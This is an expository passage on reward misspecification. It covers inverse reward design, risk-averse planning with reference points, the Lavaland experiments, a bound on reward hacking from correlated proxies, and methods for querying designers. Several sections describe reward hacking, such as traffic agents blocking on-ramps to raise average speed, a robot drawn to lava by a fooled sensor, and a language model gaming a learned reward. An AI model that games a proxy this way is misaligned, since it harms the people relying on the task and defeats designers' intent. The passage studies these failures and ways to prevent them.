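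| Value of a lava cell | Crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | +18 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −22 | −6 |

A robot that maximizes expected value crosses the lava. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a route's expected value depends only on the mean of each weight, so planning in expectation amounts to planning with the mean reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out. The mean weight on lava is zero, which is also the weight a robot would use if it took Alice's proxy literally. Averaging therefore discards the uncertainty about lava that the inference had preserved.

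The posterior mean can still differ from the proxy on other features. For grass, it is about −3.7 whatever number Alice typed. But in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that in practice, maximizing expected value would do little that optimizing the literal proxy wouldn't.

### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a risk-averse rule instead. The robot draws a set of weight vectors $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ from the posterior, finds the lowest value each route has under any of them, and takes the route for which this lowest value is highest:

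$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; \theta_i \cdot f(\xi)$$

The worst case is −22 for the crossing and −6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Compared with crossing, it scores 4 points lower if lava is harmless and 16 points higher in the worst case.

The robot can also take the minimum separately at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\; \theta_i \cdot f(s)$$

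Taking the minimum at each step is more conservative than taking it over the whole path, because a different reward function can be the worst case at each step. Suppose the posterior contains just two reward functions, one in which lava is worth −10 and ash +10, and one with the two values swapped. A path over one cell of each is worth 0 under both, so its whole-path minimum is 0. The per-step minimum is −10 for each cell, which totals −20, a value the path has under neither reward function.

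Despite this apparent flaw, the per-step rule proved substantially more robust when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two. They suspected that sampling was the reason. The whole-path rule needs a single sampled reward function that gives every kind of terrain a low reward, whereas the per-step rule only needs each kind to get a low reward in some sample. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample independently values each one at −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. Ten samples will include a −10 for every terrain about 95 per cent of the time, but will include one reward function with all three at −10 only about 31 per cent of the time.

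### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Unlike averaging, the worst-case rule can pick a different route when a constant is added to one of the reward functions. This is a problem because Alice's choice of proxy only shows how routes compare, so the posterior doesn't distinguish a reward function from the same function with 100 points added to every route. The constant raises every route's average by the same amount, but it can change which reward function gives a route its lowest total.

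Suppose the sampling algorithm happens to add 100 points to every route under the reward function in which lava is worth −10, and to subtract 100 from every route under the one in which it is worth +10. Each function still ranks the two routes as before, but the +10 function now gives both routes their lowest totals, −82 for the crossing and −106 for the detour. The robot, which was meant to plan pessimistically, therefore plans for its most optimistic hypothesis about lava and crosses.

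On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described running into something like this in practice. His first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and he took a long time to work out why. The constants had been drifting at random during inference, and they determined the minimum more often than the actual rewards did.

The remedy is to choose one outcome and give it the same value under every candidate reward function. This outcome is the reference point. If $c_i$ is its value under $\theta_i$, the robot maximizes

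$$\min_i\; \big(\theta_i \cdot f(\xi) - c_i\big)$$

Any constant in the $i$-th reward function now appears in both terms and cancels. But the choice of reference point can change the plan even when the robot's beliefs stay the same. Measured against the detour, the crossing is worth −16, +4 or +24, depending on the reward for lava, while the detour is always worth 0. The robot compares −16 with 0 and takes the detour. Measured against the crossing, the detour is worth +16, −4 or −24 and the crossing is worth 0, so the robot compares −24 with 0 and drives across the lava.

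A route that serves as the reference point always scores 0, so the robot will leave it only for a route that is better under every sampled reward function. (The table above had a reference point too. Its figures assume that a robot which enters no cells at all gets 0 whatever lava is worth.)

### Three candidates for the reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, one of which was the initial state. If every candidate reward function gives the starting position a value of 0, a robot that is very unsure about its options will try to stay where it is. For example, if the gold is worth 10 points and the only way to it leads over the lava, the crossing is worth −12 at worst, so the robot doesn't set out.

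Another reference point was the feature totals that the robot would collect, on average, by pursuing the proxy in the training environment. In Alice's park these were 6 dirt cells and no grass, the same as for the detour. Using training feature counts therefore gives the same result as using the detour, and the robot stays off the lava. In general, a robot with this reference point falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training.

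The last was the logarithm of the normalizing constant from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

$$c_i = \log \sum_{\xi} \exp\big(\theta_i \cdot f(\xi)\big)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely described this as controlling for how much reward is available in the environment. The largest exponential usually dominates the sum, so $c_i$ is close to the value of the best route under $\theta_i$, and subtracting it leaves roughly what the robot would lose by taking a different route. In the park, the crossing loses 16 points if lava is terrible and the detour loses 24 if lava is wonderful, so the robot crosses. If the best possible value for lava had been +5 instead of +10, the detour would have lost only 14 and the robot would have taken it. With this reference point, the robot weighs possible gains as well as possible losses, which makes it less cautious but means it may cross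 lava that turns out to be terrible.

Training feature counts did best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison. They attributed this to the similarity between their training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route like those available in training. They expected the right choice to vary by situation.

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell drew the broader lesson that someone has to specify what the robot does when it is highly uncertain about rewards, because the robot can't work this out for itself when it doesn't know what to do. The reference point determines this fallback behaviour. Filan, the interviewer, had asked earlier whether a system that infers what its designer meant would be less predictable than one that does exactly what she typed. Hadfield-Menell answered that the designer supplies the predictable part of the behaviour through the reference point.

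### How far this resembles a baseline

Choosing a reference point is much like choosing a baseline for an impact penalty. In both cases, the designer picks a standard of comparison that the agent will favor when it has no better information. The initial state is a candidate for both. A bad choice can also cause similar harm. An agent with the crossing as its reference point drives over lava, and an agent penalized for deviating from an inaction baseline puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

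The resemblance ends when the robot knows what Alice wants. In the room with the vase and the dead flowers, no weight on the impact penalty could produce the plan she preferred. Suppose the training environment contained flowers but no vase, so that every candidate reward function gives 1 point for binning the flowers, but breaking the vase could earn −5, 0 or 5 points, depending on the candidate. If staying put earns 0 points, the worst cases are as follows.

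| Plan | Value if the vase doesn't matter | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Around the vase, leave the flowers | 4 | 4 |
| Around the vase, bin the flowers | 5 | 5 |
| Over the vase, leave the flowers | 6 | 1 |
| Over the vase, bin the flowers | 7 | 2 |

The robot goes around the vase and throws out the flowers, as Alice wanted. A different reference point could send it over the vase, but it would throw out the flowers whatever the reference point, because doing so adds 1 point under every candidate reward function. The reference point matters only where the candidates disagree, whereas an impact penalty applies to every change, including those people have asked for.

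Offsetting follows the same pattern. If every candidate gives an intact vase a higher value than a broken one, a risk-averse robot that rescues a vase from the belt has no reason to put it back. But if the candidates disagree about intact vases and the reference point is the outcome of doing nothing, in which the vase breaks, putting it back is again the safest plan.

The worst-case rule has no penalty weight $\lambda$, but the robot's caution can still depend on how many samples it draws. In the park, the robot avoids the lava if the worst value it considers is below −2 a cell, which is easy to check when there are only three possible values. However, Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the IRD experiments used a Gaussian prior, which has no lowest value, so the worst value the robot considers is the lowest one it samples. If the lava weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the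 lowest of ten samples will be about −1.5 on average, and the robot will usually cross the lava. The lowest of a thousand will be about −3.2, and the robot will take the detour.

Penalties and risk-averse planning also guard against different dangers. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell said that relative reachability would keep an agent out of lava if entering it had the wrong consequences, such as making other states unreachable, but not merely because the designer had left lava out of the objective. With IRD, by contrast, the robot avoids lava because the designer's reward carries no information about it, even if entering it is fully reversible.

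### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with risk-averse planning in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The robot should reach a target quickly and avoid grass and lava. They generated maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells were alike. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared robots that took the proxy literally with IRD robots that used either approximation, Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z.

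In the side-effect version, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. As in Alice's park, lava appears only in the test map. A robot that takes its reward function literally may drive over the lava, while the IRD robot treats the reward weight on lava as unknown and goes around.

The reward-hacking version models a proxy that an agent can satisfy without doing what the designer wanted. The robot has two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target, and both are always right in training. In the test maps, lava looks like grass to the first sensor and like a target to the second. A robot whose proxy relies on the second sensor may head for the lava. The IRD robot accounts for the fact that a proxy with the same weights on the first sensor's features would have worked just as well in training, so it goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

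In both versions, the IRD robots entered lava less often than the robots that took their reward literally. This is useful because the same inference handled two kinds of misspecification that researchers usually treat separately. But these robots had either a feature that detects lava or sensors whose combined readings revealed it, and a designer who had never thought of lava would be unlikely to build a lava detector.

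Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also made the terrain latent, meaning the robot can't observe it directly. For each cell, the robot instead sees 50 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer has in mind rewards of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and can turn them into a proxy in two ways.

One way is to fit the reward directly to the observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target cells and used linear regression to find 50 weights that reproduce the intended rewards. Lava gives observations unlike those of the other terrains, so a robot that takes the fitted reward literally gives lava an arbitrary score, which may be high. But many other sets of weights would have led to the same behaviour in training, and some give lava a very low score. The IRD robot takes these into account when planning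 and avoids lava, although it has no concept of it. The results were essentially the same as in the versions with ready-made features.

The other way is to train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and to attach the rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse with this setup. The classifier has to give each lava cell one of the three labels, and one lava cell labelled as a target is enough to attract a robot that takes the reward literally. If each lava cell had an independent 10 per cent chance of being labelled as a target, a map with 20 lava cells would have at least one false target 88 per cent of the time.

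IRD did worse for a different reason. Its candidate reward functions are weighted sums of the raw observations, but the robot whose behaviour it has to explain plans using the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those observations. The inference must both find linear weights that reproduce this behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights are. Finding the weights is much easier when the proxy is fitted to the raw observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted more generally that IRD can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw each cell as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wants.

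The experiments test IRD under easier conditions than a real deployment would. No person wrote any of the proxies. In the versions with ready-made features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked them at random, and in the latent versions they fixed the intended rewards themselves. They also compared planning methods on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions before running the full experiment, to choose a rule and a reference point that suited Lavaland. A designer who doesn't know what her robot will encounter can't choose them this way, just as she can't tune $\lambda$ with a hidden performance score. The measure also counts only whether a robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect record.

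### The unforeseen pot of gold

Everything new in Lavaland was bad, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

In Alice's park, if a lava cell is worth +10, the robot loses 24 points by taking the detour. Even if lava were worth +1,000, a robot that uses the initial state or the training feature counts as its reference point would still take the detour, because the worst case for crossing would still be that lava is worth −10. IRD has no advantage over an impact penalty here. An agent with an impact penalty will accept a disruption for a large enough reward, but only for a reward that the designer thought to include, and the designer did not include one for lava.

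Missing a pot of gold is usually easier to put right than letting the robot melt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would eventually ask the designer about such things instead of avoiding them.

### Filan's objection

Filan asked Hadfield-Menell a more basic question on AXRP. Decision theorists generally recommend maximizing expected value, so why should a robot do anything else? If the robot's beliefs are right, the crossing is better on average, and a robot that always takes the detour will do worse over many such parks.

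Hadfield-Menell mainly replied that the beliefs are probably wrong. He called the Gaussian prior lazy because it makes a wonderful surprise as likely as a terrible one, even though designers know that real environments contain catastrophes and dead ends. A better prior would give extreme values more probability. Filan objected that this wouldn't help if the extra probability were symmetric, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that it would have to be only on the bad side.

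For example, if lava in the park could be worth −100, 0 or +100 with equal probability, its average would still be 0 and an expected-value planner would still cross it. If the equally likely values were −100, 0 and +10, the average would be −30 and the same planner would take the detour without a worst-case rule. Risk aversion therefore has much the same effect as a pessimistic prior, but the designer doesn't have to specify how bad the catastrophes might be or how likely they are.

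This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it brings back an assumption that impact penalties also make.

Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an agent should expect random changes to do more harm than good, and the planning rule here builds in the same expectation. That expectation comes from general knowledge about the world, not from Alice's proxy, and a robot would be wrong to rely on it in an environment where unexpected changes were usually good.

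Hadfield-Menell also argued that pursuing a goal is only one part of an intelligent system. Other parts supply the planner with a simplified picture of the world, and the planner may do better on average if it treats that picture conservatively than if it assumes it is accurate. He did not claim to have derived this, and said he would like to know which properties of the interaction between a person and a robot make risk aversion the right policy. For the time being, he treated risk aversion as desirable in its own right, much like letting people switch the robot off.

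### Staying close to a reference policy

Later work from Berkeley, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), keeps the idea of a safe default but drops the inference about what the designer wants. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. Designers usually have such behaviour in mind when they write a proxy, so the paper requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns.

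In one example, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers in a traffic simulator. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But an agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway clear and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy $\pi$ gains over the base policy $\pi_b$:

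$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_b})}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the average reward a policy earns, $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ records how often it visits each state-action pair, and the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far apart the two policies' occupancy measures are. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up, even though nobody has observed it.

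Suppose that, in a one-step choice, the base policy takes some option with probability $p$. A policy that always takes that option has a divergence of $1/p - 1$. With $r = 0.8$ and $p = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 1.8 standard deviations. With $p = 0.01$, the gain must exceed about 6 standard deviations.

This is similar to the worst-case rule with a reference point. The base policy scores 0, and the agent departs from it only when an improvement is guaranteed. But the guarantee depends on the correlation rather than on agreement among candidate reward functions.

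Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments: the traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, an insulin controller for simulated diabetes patients, a small grid world with tomatoes to water, and a language model trained on a reward learned from human preferences. For the language model, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with a chi-squared penalty on either the agent's choice of actions or its occupancy measure. Higher rewards are better.

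| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |

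Optimizing the proxy alone led to reward hacking every time, whereas optimizing it with the occupancy penalty always improved on the base policy. A penalty on actions can fail because small differences in actions can add up over time. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions can guarantee an improvement in general. The two penalties are the same for a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt.

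The theorem also gives a formula for the penalty weight, $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which the designers of impact penalties lacked. But using the formula requires knowing $r$, the correlation with the true reward, so someone has to judge at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the best one for each method. The occupancy penalty did well over a wider range of weights than the penalty on actions.

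The guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does. If the base policy never enters lava, any policy that enters lava falls outside the theorem, however high its proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues noted that this restriction also applies to improvements. When the only way to do better is to visit a state that the base policy never visits, their bound cannot guarantee the gain, so an agent that relies on it will not collect an unforeseen pot of gold.

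## Finding out what the training environment left open

Inverse reward design (IRD) interprets a proxy reward in light of the environment its designer had in mind. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell accepted that this could mean either the environment where she tested the reward or one she only imagined. A company that tuned its robot in a warehouse can give the robot a full description of that warehouse. Nobody has a record of what Alice imagined, so the robot would have to estimate that along with her goal. Hadfield-Menell compared this to following instructions at work, where an employee who doesn't know what situation his boss was picturing will miss part of what she meant.

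The two readings can lead to different beliefs about lava. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that Alice pictured a park where it can either walk around over 6 dirt cells or cut across 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell. If she never thought of lava, her reward gives it a weight of zero. If she pictured this park and still left the weight at zero, the robot would cut across, and she would hardly have wanted that if lava were worth −10. With $\beta$ at 1 and a prior that makes lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, a zero weight lowers the probability of −10 from 0.33 to 0.20. If she typed −10, she must have been thinking of lava, and the probability rises to 0.98. If only the tested environment counts, neither weight changes the robot's beliefs about lava.

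Estimating what Alice imagined therefore lets the robot use an explicit warning that IRD would otherwise ignore. But it makes a missing warning weak evidence that lava is harmless, so a robot that overestimates how far ahead Alice thought will take too many risks with things she overlooked. Relying on the record avoids this mistake but leaves some evidence unused.

IRD also ignores the designer's choice of test environments, which Hadfield-Menell sees as partly a way to communicate. An engineer who carries a vase into the test warehouse presumably wants to see what the robot does near it. The robot could treat the vase's presence as a reason to be careful, even if the reward has no term for vases.

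A robot can only guess so much about what Alice was thinking. It could also ask her.

### Comparing flights that Alice would not buy

Mindermann and colleagues proposed such a method, Active Inverse Reward Design, and illustrated it with the flight-buying assistant described earlier. The following details fit their example, in which avoiding a layover is worth \$5 to Alice and avoiding an overnight flight \$3:

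| Flight | Layover | Overnight | Price plus what Alice would pay to avoid the drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$6 | yes | yes | \$14 |
| \$7 | no | yes | \$10 |
| \$8 | yes | no | \$13 |

Under Alice's finished reward function, the assistant buys the \$7 flight, which would have been the best choice for any overnight penalty from \$0 to \$6. Even if the assistant knows her layover penalty, it can't tell where in this range her overnight penalty lies.

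To find out, the assistant offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One puts most weight on price and would buy the \$6 flight, while the other penalizes overnight travel more and would buy the \$8 flight. Alice doesn't want either flight, but the \$8 one is better for her by a dollar, so she picks the second reward function. If she chose without error, avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the \$2 difference in price. The assistant can now infer that her penalty is between \$2 and \$6.

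In ordinary IRD, a perfect designer who picks from the full set of proxies reveals only which one is best. With ten proxies, there are ten possible answers. A series of pairwise comparisons can reveal her complete ranking of the ten, and there are about 3.6 million possible rankings.

### Choosing the question

Mindermann and colleagues selected the question with the highest expected information gain:

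$$\text{Gain} = H[w \mid \text{query}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[w \mid \text{query}, r^*]\big]$$

Here $w$ is Alice's answer, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what she will answer. The second measures how unsure it would be even if it knew her preferences, because she sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the robot thinks that an overnight flight costs Alice either nothing or \$4, with equal probability. She then prefers the \$6 flight by \$2 in the first case and the \$8 flight by \$2 in the second, and with $\beta$ at 1 she picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. Both answers are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but 0.53 bits of that come from her possible mistakes, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. If the two flights were identical, her answer would be just as hard to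 predict, but the gain would be zero.

In a discrete query, the simplest kind, Alice chooses from a short list of complete reward functions. The algorithm builds the list by adding whichever function raises the expected gain most. The choice can be hard, because two functions that differ in many weights may lead to plans that are bad in unrelated ways. In a feature query, the algorithm fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the rest, perhaps with a slider that shows how the behaviour changes as she moves it.

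Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question in two simulated settings: a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and a 10×10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that the robot should approach or avoid. Most experiments used a million candidate reward functions. The robot asked 20 questions about one training environment, and after each answer the researchers measured how well it would do in 100 new environments.

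Small discrete queries led to better behaviour than full IRD after as few as five questions, even though the questions were chosen at random. This comparison used only ten thousand candidates so that full IRD was feasible. Longer lists did better on the first question because they quickly reveal what is best in the training environment. Small queries become useful once the remaining uncertainty is about the second-best options. Choosing questions by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random.

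A simulated designer, rather than a person, answered these questions, using the same Boltzmann model and the same $\beta$ that the robot used to interpret the answers. She was therefore exactly as error-prone as the robot assumed, and longer lists didn't make her less accurate, which Mindermann and colleagues called unrealistic. The results show that answers to small questions can provide more information than one finished reward function, but they don't show that a real engineer would answer those questions well.

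Like ordinary IRD, the active version can't find the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested designing the environments as well as the questions.

### One reward for each environment

A single reward becomes harder to write as the number of environments grows, because correcting it for one environment often spoils the behaviour in another. The divide-and-conquer method of Ratner and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this by letting the designer write a separate reward for each environment.

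The savings in time and lost reward reported earlier are averages over the grid-world study and a second study. In the second, 60 participants adjusted how far a simulated robot arm stayed from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Participants also rated the method 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. In the grid worlds, applying IRD to a single jointly designed reward also improved it. Some of the benefit therefore came from the inference rather than from the separate rewards, though separate design still did better.

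Ratner and colleagues varied the grid worlds to find out when the method helps most. Across this wider range of problems, it cut time by an average of 25.7 per cent, down from about half, and lost reward by 43.6 per cent, down from about 70. Its advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, both ways of designing a reward were easy, and with all five the designer had to weigh everything at once anyway. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

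In these experiments, the environments that took people longest were also the most informative. When only a few reward functions produce the desired path, people need longer to find one, but the one they find is probably close to the true reward. In easy environments, many different reward functions produce the desired path, so finding one reveals less about the true reward. A designer with limited time would therefore want to know which environments are informative enough to justify the extra work.

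### Letting the robot propose the environment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses which environment the designer considers next. Each time she writes a reward, the robot updates its beliefs about the true reward, samples candidate environments and estimates how much it would learn from each. It then shows her the most informative one and asks for a reward that works there, or for one that works there and in all the earlier environments.

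In Alice's park, her choice of the dirt path left the robot 89 per cent sure that she wants to avoid grass, so another question about grass could yield at most 0.5 bits. The park where crossing one lava cell shortens the route would yield about 0.87 bits, because her choice there depends heavily on how she values lava. The robot therefore proposes the lava park, if its set of possible environments includes lava.

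He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared letting the robot choose the environments with choosing them at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the robot's choices led to better driving in new environments than either alternative. The car crashed in one environment the robot proposed, a nearly empty road with two other cars that doesn't look difficult.

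The robot finds failures without searching for them directly, probably because the best behaviour in an informative environment differs between the remaining candidate rewards, so its current plan must be wrong under some of them. Crowded roads were less useful because earlier rewards had usually dealt with their problems.

Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution also designed rewards over four rounds, after spending ten minutes getting to know the features. The experts could decide for themselves what good driving was, unlike the participants in the divide-and-conquer studies. He and Dragan had no known true reward to compare with, so they counted violations of seven rules against things like colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The rewards designed with the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations.

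Some of the most useful proposals broke none of the seven rules. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A person watching would reject this behaviour, but an automatic test for collisions would pass it. This is a good reason to show behaviour to the designer rather than rely on a list of violations, since such a list has the same gaps as the reward.

### Asking which changes are allowed

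All of these methods try to learn how much Alice values things, but to avoid a side effect, a robot may only need to know whether she permits it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until someone tells it otherwise.

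In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The others require opening a door, and some also require moving a box. The robot first works out which permissions could change its plan, so it doesn't need to ask about a box that isn't on any useful route. It may then interrupt the user once, to ask about at most $k$ features.

The robot chooses the question that minimizes its maximum regret, the most it could lose by not having asked the best possible question of the same size. Suppose it already knows a safe route and may ask about only one of two shortcuts, crossing the carpet to save 5 minutes or going through the door to save 3. If it asks about the carpet, its regret is at most 3 minutes, which occurs when the carpet is locked and the door is free. If it asks about the door, its regret could reach 5 minutes, when the door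 is locked and the carpet is free, so it asks about the carpet. This calculation needs no prior over rewards and no estimate of how reliably the user chooses.

Minimizing maximum regret is a poor way to choose the robot's behaviour if some possible outcomes are catastrophic. In Alice's park, a robot that did this would cross the lava, just as it did when its reference point was roughly the value of the best route. This method can still do well on average. In the experiments of *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), policies chosen this way had much lower regret under the true reward than policies that maximized the worst-case value. Zhang and colleagues used regret only to choose which question to ask, so a bad choice can waste the user's time but can't make the robot change something without permission.

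In 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over a faster, greedy method was largest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

The robot in this example already has a safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers robots that don't. Such a robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or knows that none exists. Suppose every route crosses a first carpet, and then either a second or a third. The first carpet has a 50 per cent chance of being free and the others 60 per cent each. Asking about the first carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a single "no" rules out every route, while leaving it until last takes 2.24. But the robot now needs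 a prior probability that each feature is free.

Asking for permission solves the problem of the dead flowers, since Alice can say that the robot may throw them out but may not touch the vase. The robot needs no penalty weight $\lambda$, but it still needs a baseline, because Zhang and colleagues counted a feature as changed if it differed from its initial value, and assumed that only the robot changes it. This assumption fails in the miniature sushi restaurant. If the dish on the belt is a locked feature, the robot has to keep the hungry customer from eating it, as would an agent with an impact penalty measured from the starting state.

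### What the answers cost

Each of these methods takes some of the designer's time, whereas an impact penalty takes none once she has set it up. Zhang and colleagues modelled the user's patience as a fixed limit on the number of features per question. Active IRD ran for 20 questions, and the experts in the driving study worked through four rounds for each method. These were small problems, though, and a household robot with thousands of features to consider might exhaust anyone's patience before it asked about the vase.

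People also decide how hard to think about a question. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that studying this was the extension of his research that excited him most. Someone who doesn't see why a question matters may answer it quickly, so a robot might have to convince her that it is worth thinking about. A Boltzmann model with a fixed $\beta$ can't represent this choice, because it assumes she answers every question with the same care.

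The amount of computation required also limits the questions. In the driving study, the method had to plan a route in every candidate environment for each reward function under consideration. This was practical because the researchers could solve many small planning problems at once. He and Dragan noted that the approach would be intractable if each plan required reinforcement learning.

### Things that are missing from the model

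*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, unaware that this is a side effect. If the robot's model has no feature for the rug, the robot can't ask whether the rug may get dirty. Asking more questions about the features it does have won't necessarily help, and may even make it falsely confident. When Mindermann and colleagues gave the simulated designer a reward in which features interacted, a robot that considered only simple weighted sums became nearly certain of its conclusions but still behaved badly in new environments.

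But a person can bring in knowledge that the robot lacks. Zhang and colleagues mentioned a cat that escapes if someone leaves a door open. A robot that knows about doors but not about cats can still ask whether it may open a door, and a user who remembers the cat will say no. The same goes for boxes whose contents only the user knows. An advantage of asking about physical changes is that the robot can describe them without understanding why they matter, though the user still has to think of the cat when asked.

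Proposed environments can remind Alice more directly of what she left out, because she sees what the robot would do in them. If she notices that her reward is missing something, He and Dragan's method lets her add a feature, and the robot then reinterprets all her earlier rewards with that feature included. But their experiments varied only the positions of cars and cones, so an expert could not have seen an icy road in any proposal. They warned that if real conditions differ drastically from the available environments, the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

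He and Dragan also suggested drawing environments from several million miles of recorded driving, which might well include ice that no designer had thought of. The robot could single out the icy road only if its features distinguish ice from dry road. Otherwise, every candidate reward treats the two alike, and the icy road looks no more informative than any other. Rewards computed from raw sensor readings, which their definition allows, might score the unfamiliar surface differently from one another and so bring it to the designer's attention. He and Dragan did not test this in their driving experiments, which used six ready-made features.

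## The state of the world as evidence of preferences

Writing rewards and answering questions can take Alice considerable time. Lindner and Shah (2021), in the blog post *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, noted that a person has to make 750 comparisons of video clips to teach a simulated cheetah to run forward. Shah and colleagues proposed that the robot use the state in which it finds Alice's room as evidence of her preferences. This evidence takes no more of her time, because she produced it before the robot arrived.

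### Signs of effort

By the time a robot enters a home, the people there have already arranged it more or less as they like it. Shah and colleagues start from the premise that the robot can therefore learn something about these people's preferences just by looking at the home.

Lindner and Shah asked readers to imagine walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately move more carefully, even though they have probably never been in this situation and couldn't have evolved a specific response to houses of cards. They can tell that somebody put a lot of work into it and wouldn't have done so without caring about the result. Even a visitor who would enjoy knocking it down knows that doing so would destroy something another person cared about.

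Keeping a vase intact also takes effort, though the effort is harder to see. Alice has to walk around the vase whenever she crosses the room. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, argued that the likeliest explanation for an intact vase is that she wants it intact. If she wanted it broken, she would have broken it by now, and if she didn't care, she would probably have stepped on it at some point. But dust settles on the vase whatever Alice wants. Most reward functions would lead to a dusty vase, so the robot has no reason to think that she values dust.

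In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argued that the state of the world is particularly well suited to showing what a robot should leave alone, which is also what people tend to forget to specify. Alice left the vase out of her reward because there was nothing wrong with it, and people easily forget preferences that are already satisfied. When she overlooked a vase in the training room, inverse reward design (IRD) treated her oversight as approval. But if she has been walking around a vase at home for months, that vase is evidence that she doesn't want it broken, even if she forgets to mention it.

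Impact penalties rely on the same premise, which is why doing nothing is an attractive baseline, but they apply it to every change, including those Alice would welcome. Shah and colleagues wanted the robot to infer which features of the room she had put effort into, so that it could protect those and change the rest.

### The probability of finding the room as it is

In Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), time counts backwards from the robot's arrival. The robot first sees the room in state $s_0$. Alice has been acting in it for $T$ steps, starting from some earlier state $s_{-T}$. At each step she chooses an action $a$ with probability

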